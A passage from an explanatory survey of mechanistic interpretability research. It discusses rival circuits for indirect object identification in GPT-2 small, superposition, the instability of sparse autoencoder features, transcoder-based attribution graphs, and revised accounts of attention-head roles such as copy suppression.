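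On IOI with GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves that were right on every test sentence. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. When they repeated the search to find 20 sheaves, the average accuracy was 99.6%. Those sheaves used 7,382 different connections in total, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Pairs of sheaves for other common test tasks also had little overlap.

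Chen and colleagues believe that these alternatives are all active while the model runs normally, and aren't just backups that take over after damage, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first sheaf's connections, the rest of the network got only 46% of the sentences right, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections. If the second sheaf were an independent route, the network should have been able to use it, unless the 96 shared connections that were removed were essential. The second sheaf may work only when nothing else is running. Like a powerful alignment map, a search over thousands of connections might build a way of doing the task that the network doesn't use. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the search.

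The smallest sheaf has only three connections, which lead from the input to the first multilayer perceptron, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. By itself, it gets 86.7% of IOI sentences right. Head 10.7 is one of the two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that lower the score of the name they attend to. The sheaf leaves out everything that would direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, about twice as much as that of "Mary", so "Mary", the correct answer, would score higher.

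If this explanation is right, the three connections do the task by penalising each name every time it occurs. Wang and colleagues describe a different algorithm, in which some heads find the repeated name and steer other heads away from it. The explanation also implies that the sheaf should fail on passages that mention Mary an extra time, whereas the full network still ranked the right name higher on 77% of them.

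Chen and colleagues found that the full model still got at least 99.8% of sentences right when they removed any one of these three connections, but only about 31% when they removed any two. They also couldn't find a good sheaf for the whole task without these connections, although they could when they searched separately for sentences with the names in each order. As they say, no single connection is indispensable, but the group of three nearly is for the task as a whole.

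### Why there should be rivals

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why such different circuits exist. It assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores on each test prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions. Two different circuits will behave alike if their sums are nearly equal.

The proof works by counting. Take all the circuits with s connections, and suppose that no connection changes any score by more than B. Every sum then lies between −sB and sB. Divide that range into cells of width δ. If there are D scores to match (the number of prompts times the number of scores for each prompt), the number of cells is at most

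K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their scores then differ by at most δ. If the average number of circuits per cell is greater than the number that overlap heavily with any given circuit, some cell must contain two with little overlap. Small differences in the scores don't matter as long as the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin.

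For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections out of 20. If B is 1 and δ is 0.1, a single score has 201 cells, with an average of 919 circuits in each. With two scores, there are 40,401 cells, with an average of fewer than five circuits in each. With three, there are more than 8 million cells, and the argument no longer guarantees that at least two circuits match.

This limits what the theorem shows about real test sets. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and multilayer perceptron, so GPT-2 small has 156 connections and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. Even if each score needed only ten cells, the 47 scores from about two dozen prompts with two names each would need 10⁴⁷ cells. The experiments use a finer graph with more than 30,000 connections, and therefore many more possible circuits, but every extra prompt still multiplies the number of cells.

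Showing that two circuits match each other also doesn't show that either one matches the network, because two circuits in the same cell could be equally bad. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, which is much of what one would want to prove. It gives a good reason not to be surprised by rival circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the experiments.

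### Connections, shared cores and algorithms

A list of connections can still support the claim that those connections are enough to produce a behaviour under a stated ablation, but not that the network uses them and no others, which is what people usually mean by "the circuit". In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, between 52% and 79% of connections were missing from at least one other circuit found under the same condition. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find.

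Claims about single connections are safer than claims about whole circuits. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that head 8.6 affects the answer through head 9.9. They didn't claim that this was the only route, so finding a circuit without that connection wouldn't refute them.

A shared core is more stable than a full list, but its size depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tried a different search method on IOI and compared the circuits from repeated runs. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.064 when the search rewarded only scoring the right name above the wrong one, and 0.340 when it rewarded matching the model's scores for every word. Méloux and colleagues' networks also had fewer explanations when they had to compute more gates. Researchers who want a meaningful core should therefore look for circuits that match more of the network's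 behaviour, even if those circuits are larger.

Which components matter may be more stable than how they connect. Chen and colleagues found that their sheaves shared a much larger proportion of components than of connections. This is weak evidence, because the search didn't penalise using many components and each sheaf could include a large share of them.

The claim about the algorithm holds up best in the copying task. In a standard account of copying, some heads record which token came before each position, and others use this to find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found both kinds of head concentrated among the components that all five conditions share. In the largest model, the shared components included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer. The same algorithm seems to apply to every band, even though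 the lists of connections differ. But they recognised it by what the heads do, so their evidence for the algorithm still depends on describing some of the parts. In the XOR network, by contrast, two algorithms fitted perfectly, and the three-connection sheaf probably gets its answers by a different method from the full network.

A head's role may also be more stable than the content it carries. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that a head such as a name mover can play the same part in the circuit on differently worded IOI prompts while carrying entirely different internal signals. An account of the algorithm could then be right for all of these prompts even if its description of the signals is right for only some.

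## Whether networks have parts that match the nodes of circuit diagrams

Researchers who find different circuits for the same task usually agree about what the nodes are. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) connects attention heads, and other proposed circuits for the task connect heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Researchers use these units as nodes because the architecture supplies them. But training doesn't have to divide the network's work into the same units. If it divides the work differently, a diagram can connect the right units and still misdescribe the parts. For example, a pattern across fifty neurons might carry some piece of information while each neuron also has other functions.

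### Units with several jobs

The simplest mismatch between neurons and nodes is a neuron that responds to unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used small classifiers, each limited to a few neurons, to look for features in language models. It found clear examples of neurons with a single meaning and of features in superposition, where the same neurons help represent several features. So a researcher could safely use some neurons, but not all, as labelled nodes.

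Attention heads have the same problem. According to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, both neurons and heads seem to be polysemantic by default. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid building circuits from whole heads and layers because such large components have many unrelated roles across different texts. The label "copies the name it attends to" may therefore be true of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and false of the same head on computer code. This matters if someone reads "name mover" as a description of the head in general, but not if the diagram claims only to describe IOI sentences.

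Several heads can also perform one function together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that certain first-layer heads in GPT-2 small together produce an approximately linear summary of the surrounding text, which MLP neurons use as input. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A diagram with one box per head would correctly show arrows from several heads to this neuron, but the heads' combined output is probably the most natural node.

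### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis explains why a network might spread features over neurons in this way. Here is a small invented case, with two neurons and three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). The network gives the features directions 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−½, √3/2), u₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. This product is 1 for a direction with itself and −½ for any two different directions, so if x₁, x₂ and x₃ record which features are present,

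reading of feature 1 = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

The last two terms are *interference* from the other features. If the later layer also sets negative readings to zero, it gets the results in the last column.

| Features present | Neurons | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Only 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Only 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
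| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads any single feature perfectly, but two features present together each lose half their strength, and three cancel out completely. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of inputs, so storing an extra feature rarely causes interference. The arrangement is useless if each feature is present half the time, because two or more then coincide in half of all inputs.

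Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The first goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two. The second doesn't change for feature 1, and goes up for one of features 2 and 3 and down for the other. If a researcher sets the second neuron to zero on an input that contains only feature 2, the reading of feature 2 falls from 1 to ¼, but the reading of feature 3 rises from 0 to ¼. The researcher would be right that this neuron matters, but part of the measured effect would come from a feature that isn't in the input.

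Using the three directions as nodes avoids mislabelling the neurons, but intervening on one node still affects the others. Feature 1 is absent from the same input, yet the activation has a component of −½ along u₁. Removing that component lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to ¾. So even ablating exactly the right direction can make an irrelevant feature look slightly relevant.

### Features that need more than one dimension

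The post on polysemanticity lists three reasons besides superposition that a unit can be polysemantic, and so not match a single feature. Features may be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the neurons, as in Shi and colleagues' 45-degree rotation. The network may represent features non-linearly. Or it may have a compositional representation that doesn't consist of features at all, in which case no list of features would supply the right nodes.

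Days of the week seem to need at least two dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in GPT-2 arranges weekday names in a cycle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same value along Monday's direction (0.62), so this direction alone can't distinguish them. With two coordinates, the network could compute "two days later" for any day by rotating the activation about 103 degrees.

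An SAE might instead supply seven features, one for each day. A circuit diagram built from them would have an arrow from "Monday" to "Wednesday", another from "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and so on. Every label could be accurate and the diagram could give every answer correctly, but it would show a lookup table where the network performs one rotation. This is the reverse of getting the structure right and the labels wrong. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (Bhalla, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) argues that curved structures like this are abundant in neural networks and that an individual SAE feature captures only part of one.

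### Whether sparse autoencoders find better nodes

Leask and colleagues call a set of parts *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down further). A canonical set of features would make excellent nodes. Researchers have tested all three requirements, and current SAEs don't seem to meet any of them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in another so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this twice, once with the directions that determine when a feature is active and once with the directions it contributes to the reconstruction.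 A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained from different seeds on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold for counting two features as shared was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which isn't especially strict, since it allows their directions to be about 46 degrees apart.

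Some of the features that failed to reappear were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that label could predict its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. If a behaviour depended on such citations, a circuit traced with the first SAE could include a node that wasn't available in the second. Shared features had better labels on average, though.

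Leask and colleagues tested completeness by *stitching* SAEs of different sizes together. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the added features contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined SAE now included it twice, so they replaced the old features with the new ones. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete and not just less detailed.

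Their other method, the *meta-SAE*, tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions that the first one learned. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to keep few features active. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE could learn six features, with two active for a blue square, or nine features such as "blue square", with only one active. A large enough SAE will tend to learn the nine. If a later step depends only on whether the shape is blue, a diagram built from those nine features will need three arrows to that step, from "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", where the network has one. Nothing in that diagram is exactly false, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and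 shape separately.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that networks do have atomic variables, but that many don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. A circuit diagram could then have the right nodes and arrows even if some of the nodes had no good label.

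### Features that change and subspaces that don't

When two SAEs disagree, one may have missed something, or they may have described the same thing in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

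The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions used for reconstruction, let several features match the same one, and used a smaller dictionary, which Paulo and Belrose had found to increase overlap.

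Unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, usually on surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for this difference in frequency, and removing the unstable ones still harmed the predictions much less. A circuit built mainly from stable features might therefore leave out little that affects the predictions.

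The unstable features still had something in common. When Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE, these also accounted well for the unstable features of the others. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose three features occupy a three-dimensional space, and one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another learns

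(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

These three directions are also perpendicular to one another and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so none of the features would count as shared.

Suppose a later layer depends only on the first coordinate. A diagram based on the first SAE has one arrow to that layer, with strength 1. A diagram based on the second has three, with strengths ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓. The researchers would disagree about which nodes belong to the circuit and how they connect, but they would agree that this space affects the later layer, and ablating all of it would have the same effect in either analysis. So a structural claim can be right despite a mistaken choice of features if it is about the space that both sets of features share.

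To check that SAEs behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features ordinary directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small space is therefore enough to make them unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

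The shared spaces in GPT-2 were also much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features took up 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The claim that something in this 60% of the space affects the output is a reproducible claim about structure, but it doesn't rule out much. Researchers would have to find smaller groups of unstable features that share a space before they could use such spaces as nodes.

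Stability also doesn't guarantee that a feature is a real part of the network. SAEs trained from different seeds might all learn the same nine colour-and-shape combinations, because they all face the same pressure to keep few features active. But stability does help distinguish a trained network from a random one. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, even though labels could still score well.

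Other kinds of SAE are more stable but account for less of the variance in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs kept exactly 64 features active at a time and accounted for 89.2% of the variance. In an older design, which penalises activity without fixing the number of active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE accounted for only 83.3% of the variance at a similar level of activity. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues got better results by pooling features from several SAEs and using the ones that reappeared most often to start a new SAE, which reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

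### The case for using neurons

If SAE features depend on the seed and the size of the dictionary, neurons look attractive again, because everyone who studies a given network gets the same ones. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job, while Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata's standard is too loose. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret the more strongly they are active, which may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who looks mainly at a neuron's strongest activations will find a clearer meaning than someone who also counts the weak ones.

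*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits built from neurons, without first asking whether each neuron has a meaning. An MLP layer passes each neuron's activation through its own nonlinear function, then mixes the activations and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of the mixed output as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with individual neurons, and that mixing removes this alignment.

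They tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They estimated each neuron's effect on 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 new pairs, they kept the neurons with the largest effects and set the rest to their average values. With an improved method for estimating the effects, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. They needed a similar number of nodes when they used SAE features instead of neurons.

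This is good evidence that a neuron diagram can be compact and faithful, but only weak evidence that each of its nodes has a single meaning. The task depends only on the distinction between singular and plural, which 200 polysemantic neurons could jointly encode while serving other functions in other sentences. Replacing the remaining neurons' activations with averages also preserves whatever those neurons contribute equally to all the sentences. The diagram could therefore include the right neurons without establishing what any of them represents.

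Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that neurons scored substantially worse on automated tests of interpretability than features from transcoders, which are models trained to imitate MLP layers. Neurons scored worse even when the researchers ignored their weaker activations. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues measured how few nodes a behaviour needs, while Ameisen and colleagues measured how well people or models can describe the nodes. Researchers who care mostly about structure have a better reason to use neurons than those who want to label the nodes.

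Others start with neurons but divide them further. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a neuron's weights into cleaner directions without running any text through the model.

### Changing the network, or dividing its weights

Another approach is to train networks whose units are easier to use as nodes. Anthropic tried this with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its share of a total that strongly favours large values:

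SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For four neurons with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), the first activation falls only to about 3.8. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron's share is a quarter, so each activation falls to 0.25. The function therefore penalises spreading a feature across many neurons. According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the function made neurons much more interpretable, but without other changes the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller.

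In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues, as Arora and colleagues describe it, trained a model directly to have sparse circuits. One way to do this is to force most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections and a researcher has fewer arrows to account for. If this works, the network's units will match the diagram's nodes much better. But an ordinary network that does the same task might be organised differently, so the result is most useful to someone willing to deploy the sparse one.

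Parameter decomposition keeps the original network but looks for parts in its weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simpler components, most of which can be removed on any given input without changing the network's behaviour. Lee Sharkey, of Goodfire, announced one version in January 2025 and another, stochastic parameter decomposition, in June 2025. A linked paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, followed in May 2026. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* motivates the method by saying that researchers are better at interpreting the information flowing through a network than at understanding its machinery. A node found this way is a piece of that machinery, so it is defined by what it does before what it represents.

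A layer's weights alone don't determine how to divide them into components. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged. We can split its weights into one component that passes on the first number and another that passes on the second. We can also split them into one component that passes on the sum of the numbers and another that passes on their difference, each scaled so that the components add up to the same weights. If only one of the numbers is nonzero in each input, the first split needs one component per input and the second needs both. A method designed to use few components per input will therefore produce the first split. If the two numbers usually vary together, it may produce the second.

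Like SAEs, parameter decomposition depends on the inputs and on a preference for simplicity. Its main advantage is that the components are meant to add up to the network's weights, so a researcher can remove one from the network itself. At Goodfire alone, researchers are investigating neurons, curved structures in activation space and components of the weights as possible parts, which suggests that the field is far from agreeing on what the nodes are.

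### Circuits traced through a substitute

Many recent circuit diagrams don't directly describe the network they are about. To make an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. They then replace the network's MLPs with the transcoder, keep the original attention heads, and run the result as a *replacement model*.

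Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder with 10 million features, the largest they had trained for an 18-layer language model. They used passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easiest cases. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder missed:

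MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error

They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a connection strength, as in Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method.

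In one example, a language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". Unpruned graphs are far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and connections. For another acronym, their default setting kept 55 nodes.

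An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In a graph for another prompt, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt without meeting an error node, compared with 37% when they used transcoders that imitate each layer separately. When they disguised a request for malware with strange capitalisation and scrambled letters, the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

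Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reaches the output, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" earlier. Even if all the graph's labels and arrows were right, it would still omit the step that solves the problem.

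Even a box in a finished diagram may not be a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided "say 'during'" among narrower features. In such cases they grouped related features by hand. The resulting node may be closer than any one feature to how the network itself divides the work, but the grouping depends on how well the researchers labelled the features.

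### The right output by a different route

Because the error terms guarantee a match on the prompt, the match can't show that the graph describes how the model works. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that a layer detects whether two properties, a and b, are both present:

layer's output = max(0, a + b − 1)

In the text used to train the transcoder, a and b always occur together. The transcoder can then reproduce the layer perfectly with a feature that depends only on a.

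| a, b | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On an input with both properties, the graph has an arrow from a, no arrow from b and no error. But removing b lowers the network's output to 0, while the graph predicts that it will stay at 1. On an input with only a, the error term of −1 corrects the output but leaves the mistaken arrow in place. Describing the part as detecting a, when it detects a and b together, makes the wiring wrong as well. Ameisen and colleagues point out more generally that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's, and that the difference would show up only on unfamiliar inputs. They try to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer,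 not just the final output.

Cross-layer transcoders can also represent a computation in fewer steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Denmark, a graph from single-layer transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with first-layer features that write directly to later layers. For one such capital analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could be wrong about the effect of an intervention. If the original model passes the signal from layer to layer, erasing it halfway would stop the later features, while the cross-layer graph would predict that they continue. A claim about the sequence of steps therefore depends on which transcoder supplied the nodes.

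Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by comparing the influence between pairs of features in the graphs with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. They also made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer on, the directions of the two effects were about 37 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, and larger transcoders didn't fix this.

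These results support claims about nearby connections much better than claims about long chains. The checks on individual case studies were rather lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" and treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses to test on the original model.

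Anthropic's Dallas study used transcoder features as nodes and concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas before its capital. Arora and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with neurons as nodes. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering the groups' activations. The models were different, so this doesn't confirm the original graph's details, and in both studies the researchers recognised the steps by describing what groups of nodes did. But the two-step account can't be just a by-product of the transcoder, because Arora and colleagues didn't use one.

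## Cases where the account of a part was revised

The two-step account of the Dallas prompt still held when the kind of node changed. A harder test is whether an account of structure still holds after someone corrects the description of a part. Researchers have re-examined three explanations closely enough to show what happens after such a correction: the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, an account of how small networks add numbers as if on a clock face, and an account of how they combine the elements of a mathematical group.

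### The seven classes of head in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 attention heads into seven classes. The table describes what they thought each class does with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
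| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for "subject") |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11, including 9.0 and 10.10 | Take over if someone removes the name movers |
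| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |

The evidence for these roles was uneven. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether name movers copy names. They checked only that the duplicate token heads attend to earlier occurrences of a token in random text, and said they had skipped further checks for lack of time. Only four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers before the name movers were removed.

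The list of parts was also incomplete, because it covered only heads and Wang and colleagues left the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) running throughout. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones at once left the model unable to do the task.

Their best-measured claim about content concerns the S-inhibition heads, which carry both the repeated name and its position. By reversing each signal separately, they found that

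logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes during training. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and proposed a more general role. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI sentences, the name movers make the earlier prediction,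 "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers its score.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. And for 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends more strongly to that token than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

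effect explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left ÷ change with the head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%, but it falls to 45% when the measure is the absolute change in the model's loss. The same kind of ablation preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. So the head's main role is probably copy suppression, but 76.9% overstates how much of its behaviour is specific to that role.

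The old description of the head's role is still true on IOI sentences, where the head does attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. But the description was coarse, because the head also does this with words that aren't names. The broader description, that the head lowers the score of the word it attends to, needed some adjustment too. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head may still be useful because it hedges, since it does reduce the model's overconfidence, but McDougall and colleagues leave open why such heads form.

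Correcting the account of what the negative heads do also changed the account of how they connect to other heads. Wang and colleagues had described the negative heads as sharing all the properties of name movers except for writing in the opposite direction, though they noted in an appendix that later heads of these kinds depend on earlier ones. If the negative heads respond to predictions, however, where they attend should depend on the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

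This connection helps explain why the model still performs so well without its name movers. Once they stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, because the name movers normally keep them from attending to the name.

The new arrow is better established than its label. If head 10.7 simply reads off the current prediction, it should respond to the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary". But the remainder of their output affected where the head attended slightly more, and McDougall and colleagues aren't sure what that remainder represents. They had identified the source of the signal but only some of its content, which is good evidence that research on wiring can get ahead of research on content.

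### What the other heads transmit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether a few properties of the sentence account for what the heads in the circuit pass on. They approximated each activation as a sum of vectors:

activation ≈ average + v(name to output) + v(repeated name) + v(order of the names)

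Each vector is the average activation over sentences with a given value of a property, minus the overall average. Makelov and colleagues report that sums of these vectors were sufficient for the model to do the task and that removing them damaged its performance. This supports Wang and colleagues' account of the content, but the support isn't independent, because Makelov and colleagues chose the three properties from that account. They tried other sets of properties, and none did better. One richer set approximated the same vectors in different terms, so a good fit doesn't show that the model divides the information in exactly this way.

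In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) noted that many places in the circuit carry both the repeated name and the order. The queries of name mover 10.0 carry all three properties. A diagram that assigned only one property to each of these places would therefore be incomplete, even if all its arrows were right.

The two orders of the names may also involve slightly different mechanisms. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task through sparse autoencoder features on one sentence and a version with the first two names swapped. The features led back to much the same heads, but with subtle differences between the two versions that earlier studies had not looked for. The study used only one pair of sentences, so it's hard to know how general these differences are.

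### Sentences with more repeated names

Wang and colleagues had shown that the full model often still answers correctly when both names occur twice, although their three-step algorithm would discard both. They hadn't run the circuit alone on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adding short sentences such as "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt. The table gives the logit differences.

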